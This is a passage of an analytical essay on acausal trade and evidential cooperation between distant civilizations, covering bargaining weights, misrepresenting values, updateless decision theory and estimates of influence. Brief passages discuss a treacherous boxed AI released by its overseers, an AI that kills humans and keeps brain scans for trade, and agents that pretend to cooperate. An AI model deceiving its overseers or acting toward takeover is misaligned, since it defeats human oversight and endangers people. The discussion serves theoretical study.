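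Both solutions depend on what would happen without a deal, and threats could change that. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each on their own and could get 4 each by cooperating. But the second player can threaten to do something that would leave the first with −3 and itself with 2. If we measure gains from that outcome, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, so the first gets less than the 3 it would get with no deal and no threat. Treutlein doubts that threats are relevant to ECL, where nobody makes any, but leaves open which no-deal outcome to measure from.

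A weak participant can get less if the others are able to form a smaller pact without it. Treutlein describes three players who would each get 3 on their own. The first two can help each other a great deal and can also help the third, but the third can do very little for them. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the player who contributes least gains most. But the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, and one stable outcome gives them that and leaves the third with its original 3. Our civilization might be in the third player's position if it has little to offer.

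### Having weight without having much effect

A value system with a high weight can still have little effect if other civilizations doubt that its holders exist. Treutlein models two equally common types of civilization with square-root utility. If a civilization thinks that any other civilization is equally likely to belong to either type, half of the expected benefit it produces goes to the other type. That share falls to 10 per cent if it puts the chance that another civilization belongs to the other type at one in four, and to about 1 per cent if it puts the chance at one in ten. In the model, doubt that the others would cooperate has the same effect as doubt that they exist. The model assumes many civilizations of each type, and Treutlein is unsure what would happen if there were nearly as many types as civilizations.

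Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk lists further differences between participants that complicate any rule:

- Some value systems are more common than others among agents who cooperate, and some are easier to benefit.
- Some are better known. Many civilizations have presumably thought of something like utilitarianism, but few will guess a value system that depends on one species' peculiar history.
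- Participants know different amounts about one another's values, have different expertise and are at different stages of development.
- Some have already invested heavily in other plans or dislike risk more.
- Some have more reason to think about cooperation in the first place, for instance because others are working against their goals.
- Holders of minority values may be drawn to whatever has high status in the wider community.

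Under some weighting rules, a value system's weight depends directly on how common it is. Under variance normalization, a value system that is hard to benefit gets more weight, so the rare chances to help it matter more. Whatever its weight, a value system has less effect if it is obscure or if others are uncertain what its civilization wants, and distinctively human values may well be obscure. Each new participant also reduces the share of attention that the others can expect.

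In principle, Gloor would weight value systems by how common and powerful their supporters are, predict what imperfect participants would do with those weights, and then adjust the weights until everyone gained about equally. Gloor tells human readers not to attempt this, but the simpler rules they would use instead are open to self-serving bias. For example, someone whose values most others share might accept a crude rule that helps popular causes. Participants with unusual values don't have the same reason to accept that rule, so they may well choose a different one.

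### Rewards for changing or misreporting values

A participant might try to increase its influence by misrepresenting what it wants. If everyone added up the utilities that participants reported, a participant could multiply its own by 100. Range normalization prevents this, but it still rewards agents for dividing outcomes sharply into good and bad. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every efficient way of scaling utilities is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one participant a dictator.

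*Lying in negotiations* proves that, under bargaining rules in general, a liar who knows an honest party's preferences can get any outcome that the rule would choose for the honest party and some possible partner. The liar only has to claim that partner's preferences. In the example with 120 units, B could claim that getting exactly 29 would be slightly better than no deal and that any other division would be a disaster. The Nash solution would then give B 29 and leave A with 91. Only rules that pick one party at random to decide everything seem to be immune, and they give up most of the gains from trade.

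Others might not believe such an extreme claim, so economists have also studied milder distortions. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) reviews work on the case where everyone knows which outcomes each party prefers but not how quickly its utility levels off as it gets more. Under the Nash solution, a party does best by claiming that its utility levels off as little as possible. Suppose A's utility is proportional to its resources, while B's grows with the logarithm of its own. An honest B would get about 18.5 of the 120 units, but it could get 20 by claiming that its utility is also proportional to its resources.

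If the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer, the results start to resemble those of a market. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) showed that when two agents divide a stock of goods by the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and both may lie, every outcome that a competitive market would produce from equal incomes is an equilibrium. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* found the same for the sum of range-normalized utilities. Kıbrıs let the agents start with different amounts and again found market outcomes among the equilibria, this time based on what each agent owned. If this carries over to civilizations, strategic lying could lead even a rule that ignores wealth to favour wealthy participants.

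This result may not carry over fully, because goods in these markets benefit only their owner, while a happy society in one region might please every participant who values happiness. Kıbrıs also studied goods that everyone enjoys and found that lying could lead to an inefficient outcome even with only two agents, unless the agents' real preferences met an extra condition.

Civilizations beyond each other's horizons also can't send each other false reports. In ECL nobody reports anything, and in acausal trade each participant relies on its own model of the others. Among other remedies, *Lying in negotiations* suggests inspecting the other side's code, and a good enough model would serve the same purpose. But neither would help against a participant that had actually changed its values. If B's makers built an AI whose utility grew in direct proportion to its resources, A could predict the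 AI's preferences perfectly, and the Nash solution would still give B 20 units instead of 18.5.

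## Can an act in our universe change what the others aim at?

When B built an AI with new preferences, A gave it a larger share of the 120 units because A could predict what the AI wanted. But civilizations beyond our horizon receive no information from us, so a change in our values might not change their behaviour.

### A change in the sum

Suppose civilization *j* stops wanting what its utility function uⱼ describes and comes to want what another function, uⱼ′, describes. If every weight stays the same, the compromise utility function changes by

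λⱼ(uⱼ′ − uⱼ),

the difference between the new values and the old ones, multiplied by the civilization's weight. Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Oesterheld writes this down, but it follows from the weighted sum by subtraction. The weights may also move. Under the Nash solution they depend on the outcome of the bargain, so one civilization's new values can alter everybody's weight.

Suppose there are four civilizations with equal weights. Three want music and ours wants mathematics, so a quarter of the total weight is on mathematics. If we then stop wanting mathematics and want gardens instead, that quarter of the weight moves to gardens. If the other three never find out, they will keep doing mathematics for us even though no civilization wants it anymore.

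The shared aim is therefore different from any participant's estimate of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the ideal compromise function as reflecting the distribution of values among all cooperators. By that standard, the aim changes as soon as our values do. But each participant can act only on its own estimate, which may stay the same when the aim changes. Our successors would know about the gardens and could take them into account here, in one region out of four.

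Many changes of mind wouldn't alter the part of uⱼ that matters to others. Oesterheld argues that distant cooperators need to consider only our *far values*, meaning what we want to happen far away from us. For example, many people who favour legal cannabis would still be annoyed if their own daughter started smoking it. A civilization beyond the horizon can't affect what the daughter does, so it wouldn't need to consider a change in her parents' feelings about it.

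Other civilizations might also try to serve the values we would hold after reflection, not the ones we hold now. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water without knowing it is poisoned, giving it to her doesn't give her what she really wants. A civilization that idealized our values this way would ignore any change that we would reverse on reflection. But Oesterheld points out that people, even philosophers, can reach different moral conclusions depending on the order in which they meet the arguments. If so, events here could still affect which values we would hold after reflection.

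### Would they have done anything differently?

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to explain when agents have reason to cooperate without contact. In the original problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it predicts that you will take just that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Agents who cooperate with their copies generally leave the $1,000. In Soares's variant, the predictor fills both boxes no matter what you will do, and the same agents take both.

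With these sums, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time for leaving the $1,000 to pay. But what the predictor does must depend at least slightly on what you do. Soares adds that such an agent, if it had no other games to consider, would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

He was arguing that an AI with alien goals wouldn't spare us part of the universe out of fellow feeling. Suppose people keep such an AI locked up, inspect its code, guess that there is a 50 per cent chance it will share the universe with them, and let it out. They would also have let out a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by sharing.

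Soares's condition is about decisions to cooperate, but we can extend it to changes of values. If another civilization would have made the same guess about us whether we wanted mathematics or gardens, we can't influence it by wanting gardens. Where the guess comes from determines whether it depends on us. The civilization might reconstruct our history in detail, know only what civilizations are like in general, or eventually meet our successors. None of these writers divides the possibilities this way, but their arguments are relevant to all three.

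### If others reconstruct our history

A powerful enough civilization might predict us from the laws of physics and the early state of the universe. If its model were good enough, it would include our change from mathematics to gardens, and the civilization's estimate of the shared aim would shift by as much as the sum did.

Our act wouldn't have caused the shared aim to change. An astronomer's table of future eclipses depends on how the Moon moves, because a competent astronomer would have printed different dates if the Moon had a different orbit. But an eclipse next year can't alter a table printed last year. The two agree because the astronomer worked out what the Moon was going to do. A distant model of us would agree with us for the same reason, and its makers might have finished it before the Earth existed.

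We also could not invalidate the modellers' predictions by changing our values on purpose. A good model would include our reading about acausal trade, our deciding that a change would benefit us, and the change itself.

The "possible mechanisms" in Cotton-Barratt's remark would be evidential, since nothing would travel outwards from here. They are evidential in a slightly wider sense than in Hofstadter's game, because our choice is evidence about somebody's prediction of us, not about what similar players choose. Someone who accepts evidential reasoning can treat the others' estimates as depending partly on our choices. A causal decision theorist will reply that the estimates were already fixed, and that Cotton-Barratt's claim is false of any civilization our signals can't reach.

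It is also doubtful that anyone could model us so well. Soares raised the problem in an exchange about whether distant civilizations might offer an AI something in return for sparing its makers. To do so, those civilizations would have to tell us apart from other humanlike civilizations that look just as plausible but almost never occur. He compared this to a gas that has spread out from the corner of a chamber. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but extremely hard to pick out the arrangements that would return to the corner if time were reversed. He thought the amount others could offer for us in particular would roughly halve with every yes-or-no question about us that they couldn't answer.

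Quantum physics may make some of those questions unanswerable. If chance events helped shape what people here came to value, even a perfect model of the early universe would produce a range of human histories, some with gardens and some without. On the many-worlds view, all these histories would be real, and the modellers would be right to include them.

Soares's opponent in that exchange argued that a bargain could work even if the distant party had simulated a quite different AI, as long as neither AI could tell whether it was the simulated one. That may be true, but it shows only that the parties could cooperate. A distant party that had simulated the wrong civilization would still be mistaken about what we want.

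Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks civilizations could avoid an endless loop of mutual prediction if each wrote a short proof about the other instead of running simulations. One tool for this is Payor's lemma, which takes six lines to prove. Suppose a group will cooperate if it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that we cooperate, then we cooperate." The lemma shows that this group does cooperate. But a proof about another civilization has to start from facts about it. The lemma can help two parties who know each other's policies, but they can't use it to learn each other's values.

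### If others know only the statistics

Oesterheld notes that a participant in ECL only has to benefit many other cooperators and needn't know whether any particular species is among them, so it doesn't need facts about us in particular. It can theorize about how values evolve and extrapolate from its own civilization, though that is a tiny sample. Oesterheld thinks that studying the cooperators on Earth gives "very weak evidence" about the compromise utility function, and a civilization elsewhere can't study those cooperators.

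A civilization that works like this will reach the same estimate whatever we come to want, so our influence on it is zero rather than just small. If you give up smoking, your insurer's mortality tables may eventually change slightly, but the tables of an insurer that has never had a customer in your country won't. Any estimate of our influence therefore depends heavily on how likely others are to notice us.

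They might lose very little by not noticing. Oesterheld describes two ways agents' values could be distributed. If the values form small clusters with empty space between them, a participant whose estimate is slightly wrong may end up serving values that nobody has. If the values fill a compact region, the same mistake only means that the participant helps slightly different cooperators than it intended.

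Oesterheld leans towards the second map, at least for variations on human values. If history had gone a little differently, the Bible might have required fasting during Ramadan, and in a large enough universe there are places where it does. If he is right, our change from mathematics to gardens would be one small movement within a crowded region, and the others' estimates would remain almost as accurate as before.

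The statistics would be different if a great many civilizations like ours made the same change. Our own change might be evidence that they had, but that would be a separate route to influence, which doesn't require anyone to notice us.

### Does each civilization have a vote?

Critch nevertheless thinks that every civilization has a say. His idea of "acausal normalcy" is that civilizations should work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value and produce that, instead of concentrating on deals with particular partners, because many others will then reward them at the same time. He also describes a society of civilizations in which each casts "some kind of vote" on what the society values or tolerates. A civilization could also promote a norm against certain kinds of trade by refusing to take part in them, much as a country imposes an embargo.

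The commenter who called their own values one sample among countless others was replying to Critch, but the two views are compatible. The comment seems to leave an individual civilization with almost no say, but it is about how to estimate the shared aim, whereas Critch was discussing what determines it. Similarly, a voter's ballot counts toward the result of an election even though it tells her hardly anything about who will win.

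Unlike in a real election, nobody collects the votes Critch describes, so civilizations beyond our horizon could take account of ours only by predicting it. Critch doesn't explain how they would predict each civilization's vote separately, but his examples suggest that they might not need to. He expects the most widely accepted norms to include respect for boundaries. For example, a visitor should get your consent before entering your home, and aliens should get ours before visiting Earth. Civilizations can agree on such norms at a distance because almost anyone could think of them. For the same reason, a change in what one species wants is unlikely to alter them.

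If we embargoed something that other civilizations want by refusing to make it in our own region, they would immediately get less of it, whether or not anyone had foreseen the refusal. But they would change their own behavior only if they expected refusals, and they could expect refusals from civilizations in general without expecting one from us.

Dai asked Critch why civilizations would adopt norms instead of merging their utility functions. Critch replied that merging is risky because another party might, for instance, have given itself exaggerated preferences to exploit the merger. Civilizations would therefore first need norms about how, and how far, to merge. On this view, they would also have to vote on how to combine their preferences.

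Bostrom also allows that civilizations may have some legitimate influence over cosmic norms, but leaves open how much each would have. There might be one vote for each person, country or civilization, or for each unit of energy or computation. Older or more powerful civilizations might have extra votes, and so might those with certain kinds of preferences. Bostrom warns against choosing whichever scheme seems fairest to us and insisting on it. Insisting also wouldn't work, since others decide how much weight to give our values.

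### One more draw from the same distribution

Building a superintelligent AI appears to be an unusually good opportunity to change what a civilization wants. But Bostrom considers an argument that the goal we choose for the AI might make little difference to the other members of the cosmic host. The argument assumes that humanlike civilizations built all the members, that no member has goals that refer to itself, and that the members are so numerous and varied that many of them already have whatever goal we might give our AI. If so, whatever we do, we seem to add one more AI drawn from the same distribution as the rest.

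Bostrom asks whether this would be fair to the existing members, and on these assumptions it might seem to be. The argument also matters for our influence, because an AI that wants gardens would join a great many others that already want them.

However, Bostrom thinks the inference stands "on very shaky ground". The host may have members that no humanlike civilization built, possibly including supernatural ones, and humanlike civilizations may tend to produce unusual values. Cosmic norms might also favour members with more resources or power, or express ideals that the members have in common, rather than simply reflect how common each goal is. AIs may also have goals that refer to themselves. If every AI wants high reward for itself, one more AI with "the same" goal doesn't help the others.

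These doubts weaken the argument, but they don't necessarily give us more influence. If human values are unusual, our AI could add something rare to the sum, but civilizations that rely on statistics would then be less likely to take it into account. Weighting values by power would help us only if our AI had more power than most. An AI that wants reward for itself adds a new term to the sum, since nobody else wants reward for that particular AI, but nobody beyond the horizon can give it any.

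### If others meet our successors

Ordinary causal influence becomes possible if our successors meet another civilization. Bostrom's examples of how a young civilization might come within the host's reach include physical contact with more advanced aliens and the creation of a superintelligence that joins the host. If we live in a computer simulation, whoever runs it could already observe what we want. None of this requires an unusual decision theory, because aliens who see our gardens can revise their estimate as they would after learning any other fact.

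We might not have to survive to influence the shared aim. Soares thinks an AI that killed us might first scan human brains and keep the scans, in case it later met aliens who would trade for them. The aliens could then find out what people had wanted.

Contact would also give us a reason to mislead others. Oesterheld observes that when cooperation depends on how others react, pretending convincingly to cooperate can work as well as cooperating and require less sacrifice. In ECL, we gain nothing by pretending, because it is evidence only that similar agents are pretending too.

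But few participants, if any, could learn about us through contact. Our successors could meet only civilizations from the part of the universe that we can observe, which may well contain no civilizations but ours. Any they did meet couldn't pass the news on to everyone else, because messages travel no faster than light, so a relayed message could never reach a civilization that a direct signal from Earth couldn't.

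### Joining, resources and accuracy

An act here can matter a good deal to other civilizations without changing what they aim at. Suppose our region, one of the four, ignores the others' wishes until an AI here decides to join them. Our region then starts to produce music, and the three civilizations that love music get more of what they want, but their aims stay the same.

Bostrom expects AI to make a large difference of this kind. Cosmic norms may have very little effect here now, because we often don't know what they require or lack the motivation to follow them, and we have almost no power beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence would be better at working out the norms and far more able to act on them. Critch doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey such norms, so whether our region joins may depend on how people build the AIs.

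Bostrom also thinks that other members of the host would probably care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about which goals it has. How cooperative it is depends partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily it can get enough of what it wants. Most people would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, so an AI with human values might be fairly easy to satisfy.

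Joining can also change the content of the shared aim. Oesterheld would exclude everyone who doesn't cooperate, so under his approach our values would enter the sum only if we joined. If weights depend on resources, extra resources can change the aim too. In both cases, as with a change of values, the others can act on the difference only if they know about it or guess it correctly.

A more accurate estimate, by contrast, does not change the sum. If our AI wrongly believed that the other three civilizations wanted paintings, it might fill our region with paintings. Correcting the mistake would lead it to make music for them instead, but they would still make music for themselves and prove theorems for us.

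## What if the terms are fixed before anyone knows who they are?

A distant civilization that met our successors would see their gardens, but it might have committed long before not to let such discoveries change its aims. If every participant made that commitment early enough, the shared aim would depend only on a *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence. This prior would cover all the agents that could exist and everything they could want. Events in our universe can't change probabilities that an agent assigned without evidence from any universe, so we would have no causal influence over the shared aim, even through civilizations that knew all about us.

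This is probably the strongest argument against causal influence. Its parts come from Alexander and from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, though neither applies it to Cotton-Barratt's remark. Participants would have to be updateless even about what they themselves want, which is much harder to justify than being updateless about other things.

### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard case for being updateless is a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. In the version in *The Hour I First Believed*, God tells you that he decided yesterday to toss a coin today. On heads, he would ask you for $5. On tails, he would give you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would have paid on heads. His predictions are always right. The coin came up heads, and you have to decide whether to pay.

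Most people don't want to pay, because paying can no longer get them anything. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5, or $499,997.50 on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Even if God is fallible, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance of a reward on tails by more than one in 200,000.

Anyone who can commit before the toss to paying should do so. An updateless agent doesn't need a separate commitment for each such game, because it always follows the policy it would have chosen before learning how things turned out. It still uses what it learns. In Oesterheld's example, an updateless agent that bites into a foul-tasting apple throws the apple away like anybody else, since that was the best policy in advance too. It behaves unusually only in cases like the mugging, where what it would do in one situation affects what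 it gets in another.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to wealth. A poor person might tell a rich one, "If our positions had been reversed, I would have helped you, provided I predicted that you would help me." Powerful AIs that accepted this reasoning might give weak ones more weight than their resources would earn them, because they could have been weak themselves. In that case, a civilization couldn't increase its weight by acquiring more resources. Alexander admits he skips some complications, such as whether the poor person can really predict the rich one.

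It is also unclear which situation the agents should imagine themselves in before they knew their positions. In notes on *The Hour I First Believed*, Rice points out that Dai used this kind of reasoning to suggest caring less about the enormous value a large future could hold, while Holden Karnofsky, who worked in philanthropy, used it to give long-term concerns more weight. Rice also asks what to do about an AI that never had a chance of being powerful, perhaps because one of its values is to leave resources unused. There may be no version of events in which it could have helped others in return.

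### The remote-controlled cake maker

Oesterheld uses another cake example to show how this affects weights. Tomorrow, two agents will each get some control over a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but they don't yet know which. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each will have two buttons and can press only one. The first sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 per cent more to the other agent. They can't communicate, but they think alike about cooperation.

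On the first day the two agents' positions are symmetrical, so they give both utility functions equal weight. On the second day they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Suppose that the first button gives the agent who presses it one cake and the second sends the other agent 1.2 cakes. Count a cake as 2 for an agent who prefers that flavour and 1 for the other. Agent 1 can keep a cake worth 1 or send agent 2 cakes worth 2.4, so with equal weights it should send them. Agent 2 can keep a cake worth 2 or send agent 1 cakes worth 1.2, so it should keep its own, and agent 2 ends up with all the cake.

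Agent 1 now has a reason to want different weights. Oesterheld suggests that doubling agent 1's weight might seem more natural on the second day. Each agent would then send cake to the other, because a cake would count equally wherever it went and the second button sends more. These are the results if the two flavours are equally likely:

| Policy | Agent 1, if vanilla | Agent 2, if vanilla | Each agent's average over both flavours |
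|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Revise the weights on the second day | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Keep the first day's weights | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

On the first day, both agents would therefore choose to commit to equal weights, even though one of them will end up with nothing. If they haven't committed, they can lose the better deal by learning the flavour. Oesterheld calls such information potentially harmful, and thinks it would be important to persuade potential cooperators to become updateless before they learn it. But he doubts that weights would shift much in practice. A weighting that is bad for you in this universe may benefit you in others, so to know that a compromise was bad for you overall, you would need reliable knowledge of the decisions that cooperators face throughout the multiverse.

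The agents in this example know their own tastes from the start and are ignorant only of the flavour. If agent 2 had preferred strawberry on the first day, the compromise would have been different. So the example supports disregarding news about one's luck or wealth, but not news about what anyone wants. To rule out influence through a change of values, participants would have to commit before they had any particular values, and it's hard to see whose interests they would then be bargaining for.

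### Deals with agents who never exist

Armstrong considers bargains of this more extreme kind in a 2017 post in the series *Acausal trade*. In what he calls a pre-existence deal, agents follow an idealized agreement among all the agents that might have existed. They take no account of the fact that they themselves exist and many of the others don't. The result is that everyone maximizes one joint utility function. Armstrong gives no formula, but the natural one is

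p₁λ₁u₁ + p₂λ₂u₂ + p₃λ₃u₃ + …

with a term for every possible agent, where p₁ is the prior probability of the first. If our civilization gave up mathematics for gardens, no term would change. The sum already included a possible civilization like ours that wanted mathematics and another that wanted gardens.

Armstrong doubts that anyone has a reason to accept such a deal. An agent that expects to face counterfactual muggings profits by committing to pay, but one that first hears of the game after losing the toss does not. He also imagines a version in which you lose if 17 × 19 is 323. You could commit to paying while you're still unsure of the answer, but Armstrong thinks you should just do the multiplication.

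Agents can't agree to terms before they exist. Suppose a perfect predictor tells you there was an even chance that someone with radically different and stupid values would have existed in your place. You would gain nothing by serving those values now, and you had no earlier chance to agree to serve them. Armstrong compares the deal to insurance against never existing, which "always arrives too late".

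This objection is strong if the reason for being updateless is that making commitments is beneficial. Oesterheld relies mainly on that reason, which supports committing to be updateless about what you learn from now on, without requiring you to set aside what you already know. If people built an updateless AI on these grounds, it would start from what they knew at the time, including what humans want. Oesterheld mentions other arguments for paying the mugger even if you never had a chance to commit, but considers them less well established.

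Armstrong allows some exceptions. Agents might benefit from a deal if they couldn't tell whether they were simulations negotiating before the real agents existed, or if a large network of other agents enforced it. They might also want a deal if every possible world were real and they cared about what happened in all of them, but Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade.

Alexander does assume that every logically coherent universe exists, with simpler ones existing "more" in some sense. In that case, the distribution of agents is a mathematical fact, and we can't cause it to change, just as we can't change the digits of pi. But we are part of that distribution, so anyone who calculated it completely would have to work out whether we come to want gardens. Our choice could therefore still have evidential influence.

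### A fixed rule can give different results

Participants could also fix a rule in advance without fixing what it recommends. For example, a couple with no grandchildren yet might write a will that divides their estate equally among any they later have. Each birth would then change every grandchild's share without changing the terms of the will.

In the same way, updateless participants could commit to maximizing a weighted sum of the utility functions of whichever civilizations turn out to exist. Alexander's pact seems to work this way, since it serves all the entities willing to join. The shared aim would then change when our values did, but a distant civilization would act on the change only if it found out.

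Whether updateless agents would choose such a rule depends on what the possible agents care about. If some want gardens in every universe, including those where nobody else does, they would bargain for gardens everywhere, and the other agents would plant some without checking whether any garden lovers existed. If the garden lovers want gardens only in universes they live in, gardens elsewhere would do nothing for them, so the best policy in advance would be to find out who exists before planting.

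### Whose prior?

Civilizations that start from different priors can follow the same reasoning and still end up with different aims. Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), lists its unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) and is no longer sure the theory is on the right track. When a commenter proposed a related theory, Dai said that a subjective or arbitrary choice of prior would be "pretty unsatisfying", and the commenter replied that the prior is subjective. A common way to choose a prior is to give a hypothesis more probability the shorter the computer program that describes it, but the program's length depends on the programming language, and no language is the correct one.

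The commenter expects reasonable priors to agree to within a constant factor, but that factor could be large. If it were 1,000, one civilization could give 10 per cent of its prior to agents who want gardens and another could give them 0.01 per cent.

The commenter also suggests that agents tend to flourish in the kinds of universe that their priors favour. If so, a civilization's history helps determine its prior, and its estimate of the shared aim depends on events in its own universe. An AI's designers would then have some influence over the AI's estimate, but not over anyone else's.

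Some agents may also have good reasons not to be updateless. Dai imagines a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once. Two cooperators get $3 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If 90 per cent of the population is updateless and cooperates, the updateless agents average $2.70 and the causal decision theorists, who defect, average $4.60, so the causal decision theorists have no obvious reason to change.

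Dai also points out that UDT assumes agents have no values that refer to the agents themselves, but people seem to have such values. If a woman cares especially about her own happiness, learning who she is gives her a motive to abandon a bargain made for everyone she might have been. If some participants aren't updateless, what they learn about us can still change their estimates of the shared aim.

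### The price of settling early

Countries may face a similar choice about when to make a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of achieving complete dominance through advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each side's utility grows with the logarithm of its resources. Each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. Giving each country 100 units would use only 200, leaving 98 per cent of the total for them to divide.

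The surplus falls to 60 per cent if one side's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, and to less than 9 per cent if it rises to 99 per cent. Waiting reduces the surplus on average, even though the odds might become more even. Suppose one side's chance is 90 per cent and will soon change to either 81 or 99 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus is about 6,000 units now but would average only about 4,600 after the change.

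The main drawback of an early deal is that people may make it before they understand it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent of their claim on future resources, or letting a later arbiter cancel deals that were unwise given what people could have known at the time.

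The two governments already exist and know what they want, so they resemble the agents with the cake machine more than agents who might never exist. But civilizations that settle the shared aim early would face much the same trade-off. They would gain insurance against turning out to be weak, at the risk of locking in their mistakes. If they protected themselves with a right to cancel or review the terms, later events could affect the terms again.

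A participant might also commit before thinking of all the relevant possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) illustrates this with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly, so she commits to driving straight and expects the opponent to swerve. When the opponent drives straight too, it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents might do so whatever they predict.

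If Alice is "closed-minded", she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is "open-minded", she asks what probability she should have given to such opponents at the start. With payoffs of -1 for swerving and -10 for crashing, she swerves if that probability is more than one in ten. Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded policy, even though an ordinary opponent can exploit it by driving straight to make Alice consider that such opponents might exist.

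If an open-minded civilization met our successors and found that they wanted something it had never conceived of, it would revise its prior and perhaps its estimate of the shared aim. We would then causally influence that estimate. But a civilization that had already thought of our values and considered them improbable would have no reason to revise its prior.

### If the argument succeeds

If participants really fix the joint sum over all possible agents, nobody here can change it by changing their values or acquiring resources. We could still affect how well our region serves it, for instance by building an AI that takes part and estimates it accurately.

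Whether we would have any evidential influence depends on where the prior comes from. If participants based it on how civilizations arise and what they come to want, then what we come to want would be some evidence about the prior, as it would be about a distant model of us. But if they used a pure measure of simplicity, our wanting gardens, for example, would be no evidence about the prior, because a description of gardens is the same length whoever wants them.

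We might also have evidential influence over the method. People who design an updateless AI have to choose its prior and decide whether to count agents who never exist. Their choice is some evidence about what similar designers elsewhere will choose, and a different method could change every weight in the sum. But we have this influence only if the choice is open. If these questions have right answers that any competent designer would find, we can't influence the method any more than we can influence the result of dividing 507 by 13.

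## How large could the influence be?

Cotton-Barratt called the possible influence "small" without giving a number, and nobody else seems to have published an estimate. We can make a rough one from Oesterheld's weighted sum, although neither writer does. It assumes that participants haven't already fixed terms that exclude us, and it requires invented figures for several unknown quantities.

### A tiny share of a vast total

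Suppose there are *N* participants with equal weights, and each controls resources *R*. A fraction δ of one participant's values then shifts, say from mathematics to gardens. This participant has 1/*N* of the total weight, so the shared aim shifts by δ/*N*. But the shared aim governs everybody's resources, which come to *NR*. If resources follow weights, the shift redirects

(δ/*N*) × *NR* = δ*R*.

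The number of participants cancels out, so the shift redirects δ*R*, just as it would have if there were no shared aim and the participant had spent its own resources on its own values. Similarly, if a thousand people each pay £100 into a common fund and have an equal say in how to spend it, each controls a thousandth of £100,000, which is the £100 they paid in.

For example, suppose there are a million participants with a billion galaxies each, and 1 per cent of our values shifts. The shared aim then moves by one part in 100 million. The participants control a million billion galaxies between them, so the shift redirects 10 million galaxies. Each participant, including us, redirects 10 of the galaxies in its own region.

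That total requires every participant to register the shift. If the others don't, perhaps because they know only what civilizations are like in general, our own region alone responds and the shift redirects δ*R*/*N*, or 10 galaxies. Let *q* be the probability that another participant's estimate of the shared aim reflects the shift. The expected amount redirected is then

δ*R*/*N* + *q*δ*R*(*N* − 1)/*N*,

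where the first term is our own region's contribution and the second is everybody else's.

| Value of *q* | Galaxies redirected, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 million |
| 1 | 10 million |

Unless *q* is extremely small, the result is close to *q*δ*R*. So in this model, a shared aim never gives a civilization more influence over resources than it would have had alone, and it may give it far less. This is consistent with Cotton-Barratt, who compared the shared aim with convergence through reflection.

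The averages can be misleading. If the main uncertainty is whether anyone can model distant civilizations in detail, then either nearly all the others will register our shift or nearly none will. A *q* of 1 in 10 would then mean a 10 per cent chance of redirecting 10 million galaxies and a 90 per cent chance of redirecting 10. And if others can learn about us only through contact, *q* falls as *N* rises. If there are a million participants and our successors meet three other civilizations, those three and our own region redirect a total of 40 galaxies, and fewer if there are more participants.

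A causal decision theorist would accept only the figure for our own region and for civilizations we can reach.

### When a small shift changes nothing

The calculation above assumes that utility grows with the logarithm of resources, so the best plan divides resources in proportion to the weights. With square-root utility, it divides them in proportion to the squares of the weights, so rare values get very little. If nobody else wants gardens, our 1 per cent shift gives them one part in 100 million of the total weight, and they get only about a tenth of a galaxy. A civilization acting alone would give gardens about 100,000 of its billion galaxies, so its influence would be about a million times smaller under the shared aim. But if gardens already had half the total weight, the same shift would redirect about 20 million galaxies.

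The response isn't smooth if utility is linear, meaning that another garden is always worth as much as the last. As with the cakes, the best plan then puts each resource entirely into whichever use has the highest weighted value. Suppose participants want only mathematics and gardens, and every galaxy suits both equally well. All million billion galaxies then go to whichever has more weight. Moving the weights by one part in 100 million will almost certainly leave this allocation unchanged, but there is a tiny chance that it will switch every galaxy to the other use.

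The margin is the weight on gardens minus the weight on mathematics, so it lies between −1 and 1. Our shift moves δ/*N* of the weight from mathematics to gardens, which raises the margin by 2δ/*N*. If we know nothing about the margin and treat every value in this range as equally likely, the chance that the shift carries it past zero is 2δ/*N* divided by the range's length of 2, or δ/*N*. All *NR* resources would then switch to gardens, so the expected effect is again δ*R*. In the example, we would have a 1 in 100 million chance of redirecting a million billion galaxies, or an expected 10 million galaxies.

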